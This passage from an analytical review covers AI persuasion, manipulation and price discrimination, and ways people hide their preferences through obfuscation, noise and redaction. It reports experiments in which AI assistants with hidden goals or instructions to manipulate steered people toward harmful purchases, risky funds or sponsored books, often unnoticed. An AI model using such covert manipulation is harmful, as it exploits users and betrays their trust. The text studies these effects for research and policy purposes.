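The experiments and market evidence in this section are examples of persuasion, manipulation and price discrimination. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any attempt to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is the harmful kind, which deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by misrepresenting the facts. Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for the same product for reasons other than cost.

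Inferred values give a company power over someone only if the inference is right, the company uses it, and using it changes what the person does or pays. Each condition needs its own evidence. A laboratory experiment may show that a correct profile makes a message more persuasive even if no company has such a profile, and a company may buy personalisation software that hardly affects its customers.

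In most persuasion experiments, participants fill in a questionnaire and the researchers pass the answers to the AI, so it starts with a correct profile. These experiments test whether knowing a person helps the AI persuade them, but leave untested whether the AI could have inferred the profile itself. None of the experiments below gave an AI a profile inferred from someone's past hedges, though one tried to change a hedge.

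### What a correct profile adds to an argument

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest of these experiments, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a short conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

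In some conversations, the model had information about the participant, which in the simplest version was their opening rating and their explanation of it. In other versions, the researchers also trained the models on such information, along with nine facts such as age, gender and party. The models were given these profiles and didn't have to infer them.

Without personalisation, a conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points on average. Personalisation added 0.43 points, and none of the methods added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes made more difference:

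| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using a model trained with ten times as much computing | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having open models generate several replies and send the one most likely to persuade | 2.32 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.50 |

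The gap was narrower for the leading commercial models, where choosing among several replies added only 0.63 points, but personalisation was still the weakest method. The stronger methods also reduced accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Personalisation can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose half of people move 9 points after an argument about safety and 8 after one about cost, while the other half do the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument moves them by 8.5 points on average. Sending each person the more effective one moves them by 9, so a perfect profile adds only half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people probably differ in this way, but only a little.

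The comparison may also understate the value of knowing someone. People talked about their opinions during the conversation, so a model that started with no profile could still adapt to what they said.

An earlier, much smaller experiment seemed to show a far larger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's survey answers on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

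The participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher after a debate with a GPT-4 that had this information than after a debate with a person who didn't. Later papers often cite this figure as evidence for personalisation, but it also includes the effect of replacing a person with an AI. Even without the information, debating GPT-4 raised the odds by 22% compared with debating the uninformed person. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of the profile, which increased the odds by about 49% (1.81 divided by 1.22).

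That 49% is very uncertain, with a plausible range from a 3% reduction in the odds to a 128% increase. The original paper reported the difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that raised the p-value to 0.07. They now say that the comparison cannot establish an advantage from personalisation. The result is therefore compatible with the small effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Human debaters gained no detectable advantage from the same information.

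Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies from 2024 with 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT's messages about exercise, the environment and charity had more influence when the researchers tailored them to the reader's preferences. According to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that AI-written political adverts worked better when they matched the reader's personality, though the effects on individuals were small. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report no benefit from tailoring political messages to people's demographics. They add that better models or other methods might still produce a benefit.

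Reviews of AI persuasion can't settle the disagreement because most of the studies they cover didn't use personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. Only one of the seven, the GPT-4 debate experiment, used personal information.

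Personalisation may also matter less than how well an advert is made. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between adverts by AI and by human experts. When both adverts were tailored to the participant's personality type, people chose the AI's 51% of the time, effectively a tie. When both used general appeals, such as expert endorsement or popularity, people chose the AI's 59% of the time. Neither comparison measures how much better a tailored advert does than a generic one.

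### When the profile is wrong

A real advertiser's profiles contain mistakes, and a message aimed at the wrong person may do worse than one aimed at nobody in particular. Let $p$ be the chance that the profile is right, $G$ what a fitting message gains over a generic one, and $L$ what a misfit loses. The average benefit of tailoring is

$$pG-(1-p)L$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $L/(G+L)$.

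Suppose a message that fits the recipient gains 2 points and one that doesn't loses 1. Tailoring then helps on average only if the profile is right more than a third of the time. If it is right 70% of the time, the average gain is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 points, a little over half of what a perfect profile would add. Gemini's guesses about Australians' political parties from their Facebook adverts were right 40% of the time, and at that accuracy the average gain is only 0.2 points.

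If the gain is 1 point and the loss is 2, the threshold rises to two-thirds, and profiles that are right 70% of the time add only 0.1 points on average. An observer can still profit from quite unreliable profiles if it knows which ones are guesses. If half of the advertiser's profiles are 90% reliable and the other half only 50%, and it knows which are which, it can tailor messages for the first half and send everyone else the generic one. This raises the average gain to 0.35 points.

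*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, that directly tested mismatched messages. Each participant read six short appeals for cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people, and could donate any part of a 10-cent bonus. Each set of three included one appeal that fitted the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, one that was generic, and one that fitted somebody very different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would also see an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. The profiles came from participants' own answers, so the researchers knew which messages fitted.

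In the first experiment, fitted appeals raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched appeals reduced donations. In the second, fitted appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic ones 11.1% and mismatched ones 11.0%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a fitted appeal gains 2.6 percentage points over a generic one and a mismatched appeal loses only 0.1, so tailored appeals would raise more than generic ones even if the profile were right just 4% of the time.

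Participants' ratings of the appeals' persuasiveness suggest the opposite. In the second experiment, the AI-written appeals received an average rating of 4.94 out of 7 when they were generic, 4.93 when they fitted the participant and 4.55 when they didn't. Judged by these ratings, no level of accuracy would make tailoring worthwhile, because using a correct profile brought no gain and using a wrong one made the appeals less persuasive. The researchers used the same AI-written appeals in both experiments, so the different donation results must come from the new participants, the new human writers or chance. With so little money at stake, the results don't support a firm estimate of the accuracy threshold.

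Real mistakes are also usually milder than those in these experiments, where the mismatched messages were wrong about nearly everything. If an observer guesses four traits, each correctly 80% of the time and with independent errors, it gets all four right for 41% of people and all four wrong for fewer than one in 500. Most people would receive a message that partly fits, and Caffier and colleagues didn't test how well such messages work.

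### Adapting to signals that people don't know they are giving

An AI can also respond to how someone seems to feel during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. The headset measured heart rate and pupil size throughout. In half the conversations, the researchers passed these measurements to the model and told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

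Before they knew about the sensing, participants rated conversations with it as more persuasive than those without it (3.75 versus 2.33 out of 7). Across the whole experiment, they moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. The model inferred each person's state itself, but nobody checked whether its inferences were right.

The comparison is also flawed because the researchers removed the instruction to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone when they switched off the measurements. That instruction alone may have made the model more persuasive, for instance by making it more assertive, since its replies contained fewer questions when sensing was on. In a preliminary test, judges noticed far more emotional adaptation when the model had both the data and the instruction than when it had only one, so the data did affect its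 replies. A further test could give the model another person's heart rate. If that worked equally well, the benefit wouldn't come from reading the listener correctly.

Even a correct reading would describe a temporary state. A raised pulse may show that an argument about insurance has upset someone, but not how much money they would give up for security.

### Steering what people choose

Changing a choice is different from changing an opinion, and it doesn't always require knowing what the person values. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes programs that learned patterns in people's choices and then arranged the task to push later choices towards a target. The programs had to predict people's next choices, but could do so without working out what they wanted. They succeeded in all three tasks tested. In the simplest, a repeated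 choice between two options, participants chose the target option about 70% of the time.

Akbulut and colleagues came closest to testing whether an AI can influence a real hedge. In one part of their study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. This is a partial hedge, like splitting a pension between shares and bonds. They then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to promote one of the funds, or read cards that favoured one.

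In another part, participants chose between two fictitious food supplements. One was more effective but had a higher risk of side effects. The table shows how many of the people who had leaned the other way switched to the side that the AI or the cards promoted:

| Source of the one-sided information | Funds | Supplements |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 35% | 46% |
| AI with a hidden goal, told not to deceive | 62% | 41% |
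| AI with a hidden goal, told to use manipulative tactics | 65% | 55% |

In the investment task, talking to the AI nearly doubled the number who switched, and explicit manipulation added little. For supplements, the AI did better than the cards only when it was instructed to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health made its responses duller and more repetitive. They also found that results in one country did not predict results in another well, especially between India and the other two countries.

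The AI had no profile of the participants, so the results show how far a general argument can move a hedge, not what tailoring the argument to inferred values would add. The researchers left personalised manipulation for later work. The results also don't show that participants' attitudes to risk changed. Participants had to choose the split they thought would earn the most over five years, so the AI may have changed only their forecasts. An observer who saw only the final split could mistake the AI's influence for the participant's own caution or boldness.

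An experiment on shopping advice did supply profiles, but its design obscures their effect. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to assistants built on GPT-4o. Some discussed imaginary purchases, such as a fitness tracker, where one option suited the buyer's stated needs and budget and the others were bad deals. People switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with an assistant that had a hidden aim of selling a bad deal. With a neutral assistant, they did so 28% of the time according to the paper's results and 36% according to its abstract.

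All the assistants, including the neutral one, had the participant's personality scores from a questionnaire, so the difference between them comes from the hidden aim rather than the scores. Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics didn't increase the number of bad choices.

In the most realistic of these experiments, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or one of five leading AI models. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

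| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 27% |
| AI told to promote sponsored books | 61% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% |
| AI told to promote them without being noticed | 41% |

Talking to an AI made little difference by itself. The large effect came from instructing the AI to promote certain books. The drop from 61% to 56% with a warning could easily be due to chance. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly promotional AI without a warning said they noticed any bias.

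The researchers gave the models no profiles, but participants described what they wanted to read, and the models often presented sponsored books as a match for those tastes. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models did this more. This is only a correlation, and sponsored choices were more strongly correlated with the models speaking less favourably of the other books. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, the models often had to promote books that didn't suit the reader. A real advertiser could match books to readers and might do better.

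The same experiment shows how little some choices reveal. When participants were later offered $1 in exchange for their book, between 61% and 70% took the money, although the books cost $7.40 on average. The rate was about the same whether or not an AI had steered them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro take the similar rates as a sign that the AI had created real conviction. But most people put a low value on their book, which also suggests that they had no strong preference for the AI to overcome. It would probably be harder to talk someone out of a book they had wanted for months.

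Hedges can have the same weakness. The customer from the theory section was best off insuring 60% of a possible $10,000 loss, but would be less than $7 worse off insuring 80%. If a website persuaded them to insure 80%, their premium would rise from $360 to $480. The insurer's expected payout would rise from $300 to $400, so its average profit would rise from $60 to $80. It could earn that extra $20 without knowing anything about the customer's values, because customers hardly notice being so slightly worse off. A partial hedge is hard to interpret for the same reason, since other levels of cover would have suited the customer almost as well.

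Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite surveys finding that 30–45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and they report that major companies are already testing sponsored content in AI conversations. This shows that companies have a commercial interest in steering consumers, but not that any company is using an assistant to exploit values inferred from people's past choices.

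### Charging according to what people will pay

Price discrimination is more directly linked to hedging, because risk aversion determines the most someone will pay for insurance. An insurer can therefore profit from a careful driver's anxiety by charging them more, even though, unlike a dangerous driver, they don't cost more to insure.

The three possible customers from the earlier example each have a 5% chance of losing $10,000. Depending on their γ, they would pay at most $547, $649 or $952 for full cover, and the insurer expects to pay each of them $500 in claims. If the insurer has one of each and must charge them all the same, it earns the most by charging $952 and selling only to the most cautious, for a profit of $452. If it can charge each customer their maximum, its profit rises to $648. All three are then insured, but none is better off than without insurance, because each has paid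 exactly what the cover is worth to them.

The insurer doesn't know which customer it is facing, but it can learn from their choices. The table uses the probabilities worked out earlier for someone who first bought cover at $600 and later refused it at $750. It shows the average profit from the next offer, assuming that the customer accepts any price up to their maximum:

| What the insurer has seen | Profit if it charges $547 | Profit if it charges $649 | Profit if it charges $952 |
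|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $47 | $99 | $151 |
| The purchase at $600 | $47 | $130 | $228 |
| The purchase, then the refusal at $750 | $47 | $108 | $9 |

The insurer's best price is $952 after the purchase and $649 after the refusal. Refusing a single offer would therefore save this customer about $300, or get them insured at a price they can accept. The insurer needs only a rough idea of how cautious the customer is, because even a 50% chance that they are the most cautious type justifies the highest price.

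This calculation shows what an insurer with no competitors could do in theory. If a rival sells the same cover for $560, even the most cautious customer who compares prices need not pay more.

In the best-known field experiment on personalised prices, the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra worked with an online recruitment company that charged employers to advertise jobs. The company first charged new customers randomly chosen prices. The economists used the responses, along with details employers gave when they signed up, to estimate how sensitive different kinds of employer were to price. They then tested personalised prices on new customers.

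*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023) reports that finding a better single price would raise the company's profit by 55%, and that personalising the price would add another 19%. Personalised prices would leave customers as a group worse off. More than 60% of them, the more price-sensitive ones, would pay less than under the better single price, while a minority would pay more.

Unlike the persuasion studies, this experiment covers every step from inference to effect. The company inferred price sensitivity from ordinary information, used it to set prices, and saw how customers responded. It inferred how likely a customer was to buy at each price, but not why. Most of the available profit came from knowledge about customers in general rather than about each individual, and personalising arguments likewise brought only small gains.

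Evidence on how widely companies set prices this way is much more limited. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings on firms that sell pricing tools and advice. These firms had worked with at least 250 businesses, including grocers and clothing shops, and their tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and items left in an online basket.

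The findings document a market for such tools and the kinds of data they can use. They don't show how many shoppers paid a different price because of an inference about them, or how much more they paid. The Commission illustrated the danger with hypothetical cases, such as a shop that identifies someone as a new parent and steers them towards more expensive baby thermometers by showing those first, without having to change any prices.

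The clearest evidence of harm to people who hedge comes from Britain and involves a much simpler inference, about which insurance customers would stay with their insurer. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, found that many of them offered new customers low prices for home and car insurance, then raised the price at each renewal, aiming the increases at customers who seemed unlikely to switch. Its final report in 2020 estimated that 6 million policyholders had paid high prices in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk. British rules have banned the practice since 2022.

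The insurers used their predictions to make customers pay more, but they were predicting inertia, not caution. An anxious customer who compared prices every year could have paid less than a relaxed one who let the policy renew automatically.

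## Hiding one's preferences: deliberate ambiguity, noise and redaction

A customer who expects to pay more for looking cautious has a reason to hide their caution. They could buy something that people with many different preferences buy, add random errors to their answers to questions, or remove revealing details from what they write. However, someone who changes a hedge to protect their privacy also changes how well it protects them against a loss.

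### The least revealing choice

Chorus, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2021), in *Obfuscation maximization-based decision-making*, model a person who wants to hide their preferences from an onlooker. The onlooker starts with a probability for each possible preference and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing a choice. The chooser works out in advance what the onlooker would believe after each option, then picks the option that leaves the most uncertainty. Entropy measures that uncertainty:

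$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the onlooker assigns to preference $k$ after the choice. Entropy is 0 bits when the onlooker is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely.

*Hiding opinions by minimizing disclosed information* (Tang, Ghorbani and Chorus, 2021) applies this to a restaurant that serves only steak and salad. Half the diners are vegetarians, who always order salad. The others eat meat but order salad half the time.

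| What the onlooker sees | Chance that the diner eats meat | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| No order yet | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Steak | 1 | 0 bits |
| Salad | (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3 | 0.92 bits |

A meat eater who wants to keep their diet private should therefore order salad. This works only because both kinds of diner can order salad. If the other kind ate only meat, every order would reveal the diner's diet. Ordering dinner isn't a hedge, because it involves no luck, but the same calculation works for hedges.

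The figure of one-third assumes that meat eaters aren't hiding their preference. If they all hide it, everyone orders salad and the true chance that a given diner eats meat is one-half, so an onlooker who hasn't noticed the hiding will underestimate how many people eat meat.

Repetition causes a different problem because, as Sandorf, Chorus and van Cranenburgh explain in *An introduction to the obfuscatoR package*, the onlooker's belief after one choice becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose a meat eater orders salad five days in a row. An onlooker who still thinks meat eaters choose at random now puts the chance that this diner eats meat at 1 in 33, which leaves only 0.2 bits of uncertainty. The diner wanted to keep the onlooker unsure but has almost convinced them that the diner doesn't eat meat. Chorus and colleagues distinguish obfuscation, which aims to keep an onlooker unsure,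 from deception, which aims to make them believe something false.

Most people also care about what they get, so Chorus and colleagues model a chooser who adds an option's ordinary value to its entropy multiplied by a weight for privacy. In their example, a politician votes for one of three tourism plans: one favours the economy, one favours nature, and one is a compromise. A vote for the compromise leaves onlookers less certain of the politician's priorities (2.9 bits) than a vote for either of the other plans (2.6 bits). A politician who cares equally about both goals loses no value by choosing the compromise, but one who cares twice as much about the economy as about nature gives up a quarter of the value of their favourite plan.

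A wish for privacy could therefore be one reason people choose middle options. An observer who sees someone pick the middle of three deductibles can't tell whether they wanted that amount of cover or wanted to look ordinary.

### How well people hide

Chorus and colleagues tested whether people can find the least revealing option by having 62 students play a game in pairs. One player was secretly given one of five rules and had to choose one of the three actions it allowed. The other player, the onlooker, knew what all five rules allowed and saw the chosen action. The onlooker earned €10 for guessing the rule correctly, nothing for a wrong guess and €5 for not guessing. The first player earned €10 if the onlooker didn't guess and nothing otherwise, so they gained nothing by tricking the onlooker into a wrong guess.

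Players chose the least revealing action in 59% of the 310 rounds and the most revealing one in 9%, compared with the 33% for each expected from random choice. Onlookers guessed in 17% of rounds, and 37% of their guesses were correct. A guess is worthwhile on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, so onlookers would have done better never to guess.

The players could do this well without calculating entropy, by counting how many of the five rules allowed each action and picking the action with the highest count. In 90% of rounds they chose an action with the highest count, sometimes tied with another.

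Hiding one's preferences is harder in everyday life than it was in this game. These students were taking a course on the statistics of choice, the researchers paid them to hide, and a table showed them which actions fitted which rules. Someone buying insurance rarely knows what the insurer infers from the choice of policy. The students also gave up nothing by hiding, because the three actions were otherwise equally good for them.

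Even the possibility that people are hiding their preferences can undermine an observer's conclusions. In *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) describe Alice, who prefers one political blog but may read another because she knows someone is watching. They assume that she always prefers to reveal less, and that her ranking of the blogs doesn't depend on what she reveals. They prove that Alice then always has what they call an alibi, meaning that any set of choices she makes is compatible with any ranking, even if the observer designs the menus to learn as much as possible.

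This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any behaviour fits any goal, and it has the same limit, because compatible explanations needn't be equally likely. An observer who believes that few shoppers think about privacy can still treat most purchases as sincere. Cummings and colleagues also show that inference becomes possible again under a more specific model, in which Alice subtracts a fixed penalty for each alternative she reveals she likes less. They add that observers have a reason to watch in secret, since people who don't know they are being watched have no reason to hide their preferences.

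### The price of a disguised hedge

For a real hedge, the cost depends on how far the person moves from their best choice. Suppose the customer from the theory section, who faces a 5% chance of losing $10,000, is very cautious (γ = 2). The table shows what an observer would infer from different purchases, and how much worse off the customer would be than with the best amount:

| Cover | γ the observer infers | Cost to the customer |
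|---|---|---|
| 82% (the best amount) | 2 | $0 |
| 60% | 0.85 | $17 |
| 40% | 0.53 | $71 |
| None | At most 0.28 | $362 |

Disguising one's preferences a little requires only slightly worse choices, but the sacrifice grows quickly as the disguise gets stronger. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) found the same kind of tradeoff for a radar system that hides its limits from a hostile target. Under their method, the radar departs from its best responses only as much as it must to make the target's estimate wrong by a chosen amount. Making the estimate worse requires a departure at least as large.

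Whether hiding a preference is worthwhile depends on how the observer would use it. In the earlier pricing example, refusing full cover at $750 would save the customer about $300 on the next offer if the insurer has no competitors. But the cover is worth $952 to them, so they also give up a $202 gain this year. They end up only about $100 better off over the two years, and they spend one of those years uninsured. Refusing would also stop working if the insurer expected cautious customers to bluff.

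If a rival sells the same cover for $560, hiding saves the customer nothing, and a year without cover costs them $392. For health hedges, the loss may not be financial. Someone who skips a vaccination so that nobody can guess their politics is exposed to the disease. It is usually better to hide the hedge, for example by paying cash for a blood-pressure monitor, than to change it.

### Why a short menu leaks less

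A seller can protect customers' privacy by offering fewer options, because a choice from a short menu narrows a customer's preference only to a range. *Bayesian privacy* (Eilat, Eliaz and Mu, 2021) studies a seller who offers different qualities of a product at different prices. Without a privacy rule, the most profitable menu has a separate option for every level of willingness to pay, so each purchase reveals the buyer's level exactly.

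They then limit how far any purchase may shift the seller's beliefs. Suppose a share $s$ of customers buys a certain option. After a sale, the seller can rule out everyone who would have chosen something else, and must multiply the probability of each remaining type of customer by $1/s$. On the scale that Eilat and colleagues use, converted to bits, the shift is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{s}$$

A limit of 2 bits therefore means that at least a quarter of customers must buy each option. Eilat and colleagues prove that the most profitable menu under such a limit has only a finite number of options, even though the seller could have used random noise instead. A regulator could enforce the limit by counting sales, without knowing anything about customers' preferences.

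The same formula shows how unevenly a menu can protect people. Applied to the Israeli car-insurance customers, it gives:

| Deductible | Share of customers | Shift in the insurer's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 81% | 0.3 bits |
| Low | 18% | 2.5 bits |
| Either of the two higher ones | 1% together | At least 6.6 bits |

The few customers who chose one of the two high deductibles revealed far more than the rest about their mix of caution and accident risk. Removing those options would have protected their privacy but denied them the policy they wanted.

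That loss can be small. In the menu of three deductibles from the theory section, a customer whose ideal is 70% cover gives up about $2 by taking 60%. In Eilat and colleagues' model, under certain assumptions about costs, buyers as a group are best off when everybody gets the same quality and worst off when the menu separates them completely. But the seller loses profit, and in some cases complete privacy gives buyers and seller the smallest combined benefit.

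### Random noise

People can also hide a fact by sometimes misreporting it on purpose. In a method called randomised response, a person answering a yes-or-no question tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they tell the truth, and if it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. They therefore give the true answer three times in four.

Suppose people are asked whether they have diabetes. Someone with diabetes says "yes" 75% of the time and someone without it 25% of the time, so a "yes" multiplies the observer's odds that the person has diabetes by 3 and a "no" divides them by 3. If 12% of people have diabetes, a "yes" raises the chance that the person has it from 12% to only 29%.

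The observer can still learn about the group. If a share $d$ has diabetes, the expected share of "yes" answers is $0.25+0.5d$. When 31% say "yes", the best estimate of $d$ is 12%.

Randomised response satisfies a general standard called differential privacy. A procedure meets this standard if changing one person's data cannot change the probability of any output by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. With the two coins, the factor is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

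The protection weakens with every new report about the same fact. Ten independent reports can shift the odds by a factor of as much as $3^{10}$, or 59,049, but only if all ten agree. On average, 7.5 will be true and 2.5 false, which gives a factor of about $3^5$, or 243. For someone with diabetes, this would raise the observer's estimate that they have it from 12% to 97%. An app that asks a similar question every week can therefore infer the answer in a few months, unless the person's device keeps repeating its first noisy reply instead of randomizing again.

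It also matters who adds the noise. If each person adds it before replying, nobody else holds the true answer, but the results are less accurate. If 120 of 1,000 people have diabetes, the coin method's estimate would typically be off by about 27 people. A company that collected the true answers and then added noise to the total could provide the same ε against outsiders with a typical error of about one person, but the company would know who has diabetes. Eilat, Eliaz and Mu (2020), in *Optimal Privacy-Constrained Mechanisms*, give this as a reason to limit what the company collects.

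According to NIST, the American standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have successfully used differential privacy, a tool for data analytics. It suits statistics about many people because individual errors cancel out.

Adding noise is little use against a seller who needs the exact order. A pharmacy can't send the wrong medicine to one customer in four, and an insurer has to know which policy it has sold. *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (2014) states the general problem that a differentially private procedure has to be random and so can't always produce the best outcome. A shop could still add noise to the sales figures it shares with advertisers.

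Differential privacy also does not prevent inferences that rest on facts about people in general. A perfectly private study could still find that buyers of sharps containers often have diabetes, and a shop could then apply that finding to the next customer who orders one.

### Rewriting what one has written

Text raises a different problem, because people often don't notice what gives them away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 American adults could foresee what an AI model would infer from short online comments. PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers. The comments were synthetic, so participants judged and edited words that weren't their own. The study also looked at text in general and didn't focus on hedges.

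Each participant read four comments and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes, such as age, income and occupation. Only one attribute could be inferred from each comment. Participants identified it 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random ratings. They were best at location (67%) and worst at occupation (21%). Only 8% of participants got all four right, and people who often used chatbots did no better than others.

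The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Even with this help, only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with the same information. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal details, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced them with placeholders and 12% when it made them more general. Both Rescriber figures count only the comments in which it found something to change.

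Successful rewrites removed the clue itself. One comment began "MBA felt right", which revealed the writer's education. Changing "MBA" to "my degree" worked, but one participant kept "MBA" and deleted a later phrase about careers, which did not work. In a sample of 124 rewrites, chosen so that about half were successful, paraphrasing was the most common method and the least effective. It worked 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting details and 67% for making them more general.

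Newer systems automate the search for clues. One AI model tries to infer the writer's attributes, another edits whatever gave them away, and the two repeat the process. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a small model to do both jobs on the user's own device. They tested it on 723 synthetic comments, using a much larger model, GLM-5, as the attacker and to judge how much of the meaning survived:

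| Version of the comments | Attributes inferred correctly | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 100% |
| Standard redaction by a Microsoft tool | 61% | 94% |
| Rewritten with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 76% |
| GRASP, best balance | 26% | 61% |
| GRASP, most private | 20% | 42% |

Standard redaction hardly helped, just as it failed on ChatGPT histories. AI rewriting helped a lot, but the most private versions lost more than half of their meaning. In a harder set of 500 texts, where the clues lay in the context, the most private version reduced correct inferences from 78% to 33% but kept only 36% of the meaning. Losing that much may be acceptable for a casual comment, but someone asking a chatbot about a drug's side effects has to name the drug.

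In the main test, income remained almost as easy to infer, at 54% compared with 56% in the original comments, perhaps partly because a guess of "middle income" is often right. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh didn't test whether their system can hide political views or health.

When they trained the small model with a penalty only for clues that led its built-in attacker to the right answer, it learned to disguise clues instead of removing them. The built-in attacker then guessed wrongly, but the stronger GLM-5 often still inferred the right answer. People who publish rewritten text face the same problem over time, because an observer can keep the text and try again with a better model.

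Research on identifying anonymous authors also points to the need to find the actual clue. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) reports that simple AI paraphrasing protected authors less well than rewriting guided by an explanation of what had given them away, since paraphrases often kept the original sentence structure. Small disclosures also add up, as noisy reports do. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) concludes that pseudonyms no longer offer meaningful protection, and that each detail posted raises the chance of someone linking an account to a real person.

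### Collecting less and processing on the device

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the data that a service needs. How well it protects privacy depends on which data remain. In the study of Amazon orders, a random 15% of the product categories was enough to predict gender well, whereas book purchases alone revealed almost nothing about diabetes. A shop that deletes most of its records at random may therefore do little to protect its customers.

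Deleting old records can help stop an observer from combining choices. In the theory section's example, an observer who had seen a purchase and a later refusal was 70% sure that the customer's γ was 0.85. With only the refusal on record, the observer would put the chance at 47%. But insurers need some history, such as past claims, to estimate what a customer will cost them.

On-device processing keeps data on a person's own phone or computer. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to help them choose a deductible:

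| Arrangement | What the assistant's company sees | What the insurer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant runs on the company's servers | The whole conversation, including the person's worries and finances | The application and the chosen policy |
| A program on the device rewrites each message first | The rewritten conversation | The same |
| Assistant runs entirely on the device | Nothing, unless the device sends reports | The same |

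On-device processing can keep the company that runs the assistant from seeing the conversation, but the insurer sees the same hedge in every case. The insurer would learn less only if it offered fewer deductibles or kept fewer records.

Even the first benefit depends on what leaves the device. An app could analyse years of purchases on someone's phone, delete them all, and send an advertiser only the word "cautious". The advertiser would then have the inference it wanted without seeing the purchases.

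## Legal limits on inferring values and acting on them

Where technical protection falls short, different legal rules can restrict what data a company collects, what it infers from that data, and what it does with those inferences.

Suppose an online retailer runs a pharmacy and sells insurance. One customer has bought a $60 blood-pressure monitor, two thermometers and an indigestion medicine that only pharmacies may sell, and has chosen the lowest deductible on a health policy. The retailer's software labels this customer "anxious about health". The retailer could then show them adverts for home test kits, charge them $75 for their next monitor, or have an AI assistant frighten them into buying things they don't need.

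### Collecting the data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, lets companies collect such data only for stated purposes, and only as much as those purposes require. The retailer needs the customer's order to deliver the monitor and the customer's application to issue the policy. Judging the customer's temperament from the two together is a new purpose, so the retailer would have to show that it is compatible with the original ones or ask for consent.

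The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the same principle to advertising in October 2024. In a case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, it ruled that a social network may not use all the data it holds about a person for targeted adverts without limiting the age or type of data. A retailer that searched ten years of orders for signs of anxiety would face the same objection.

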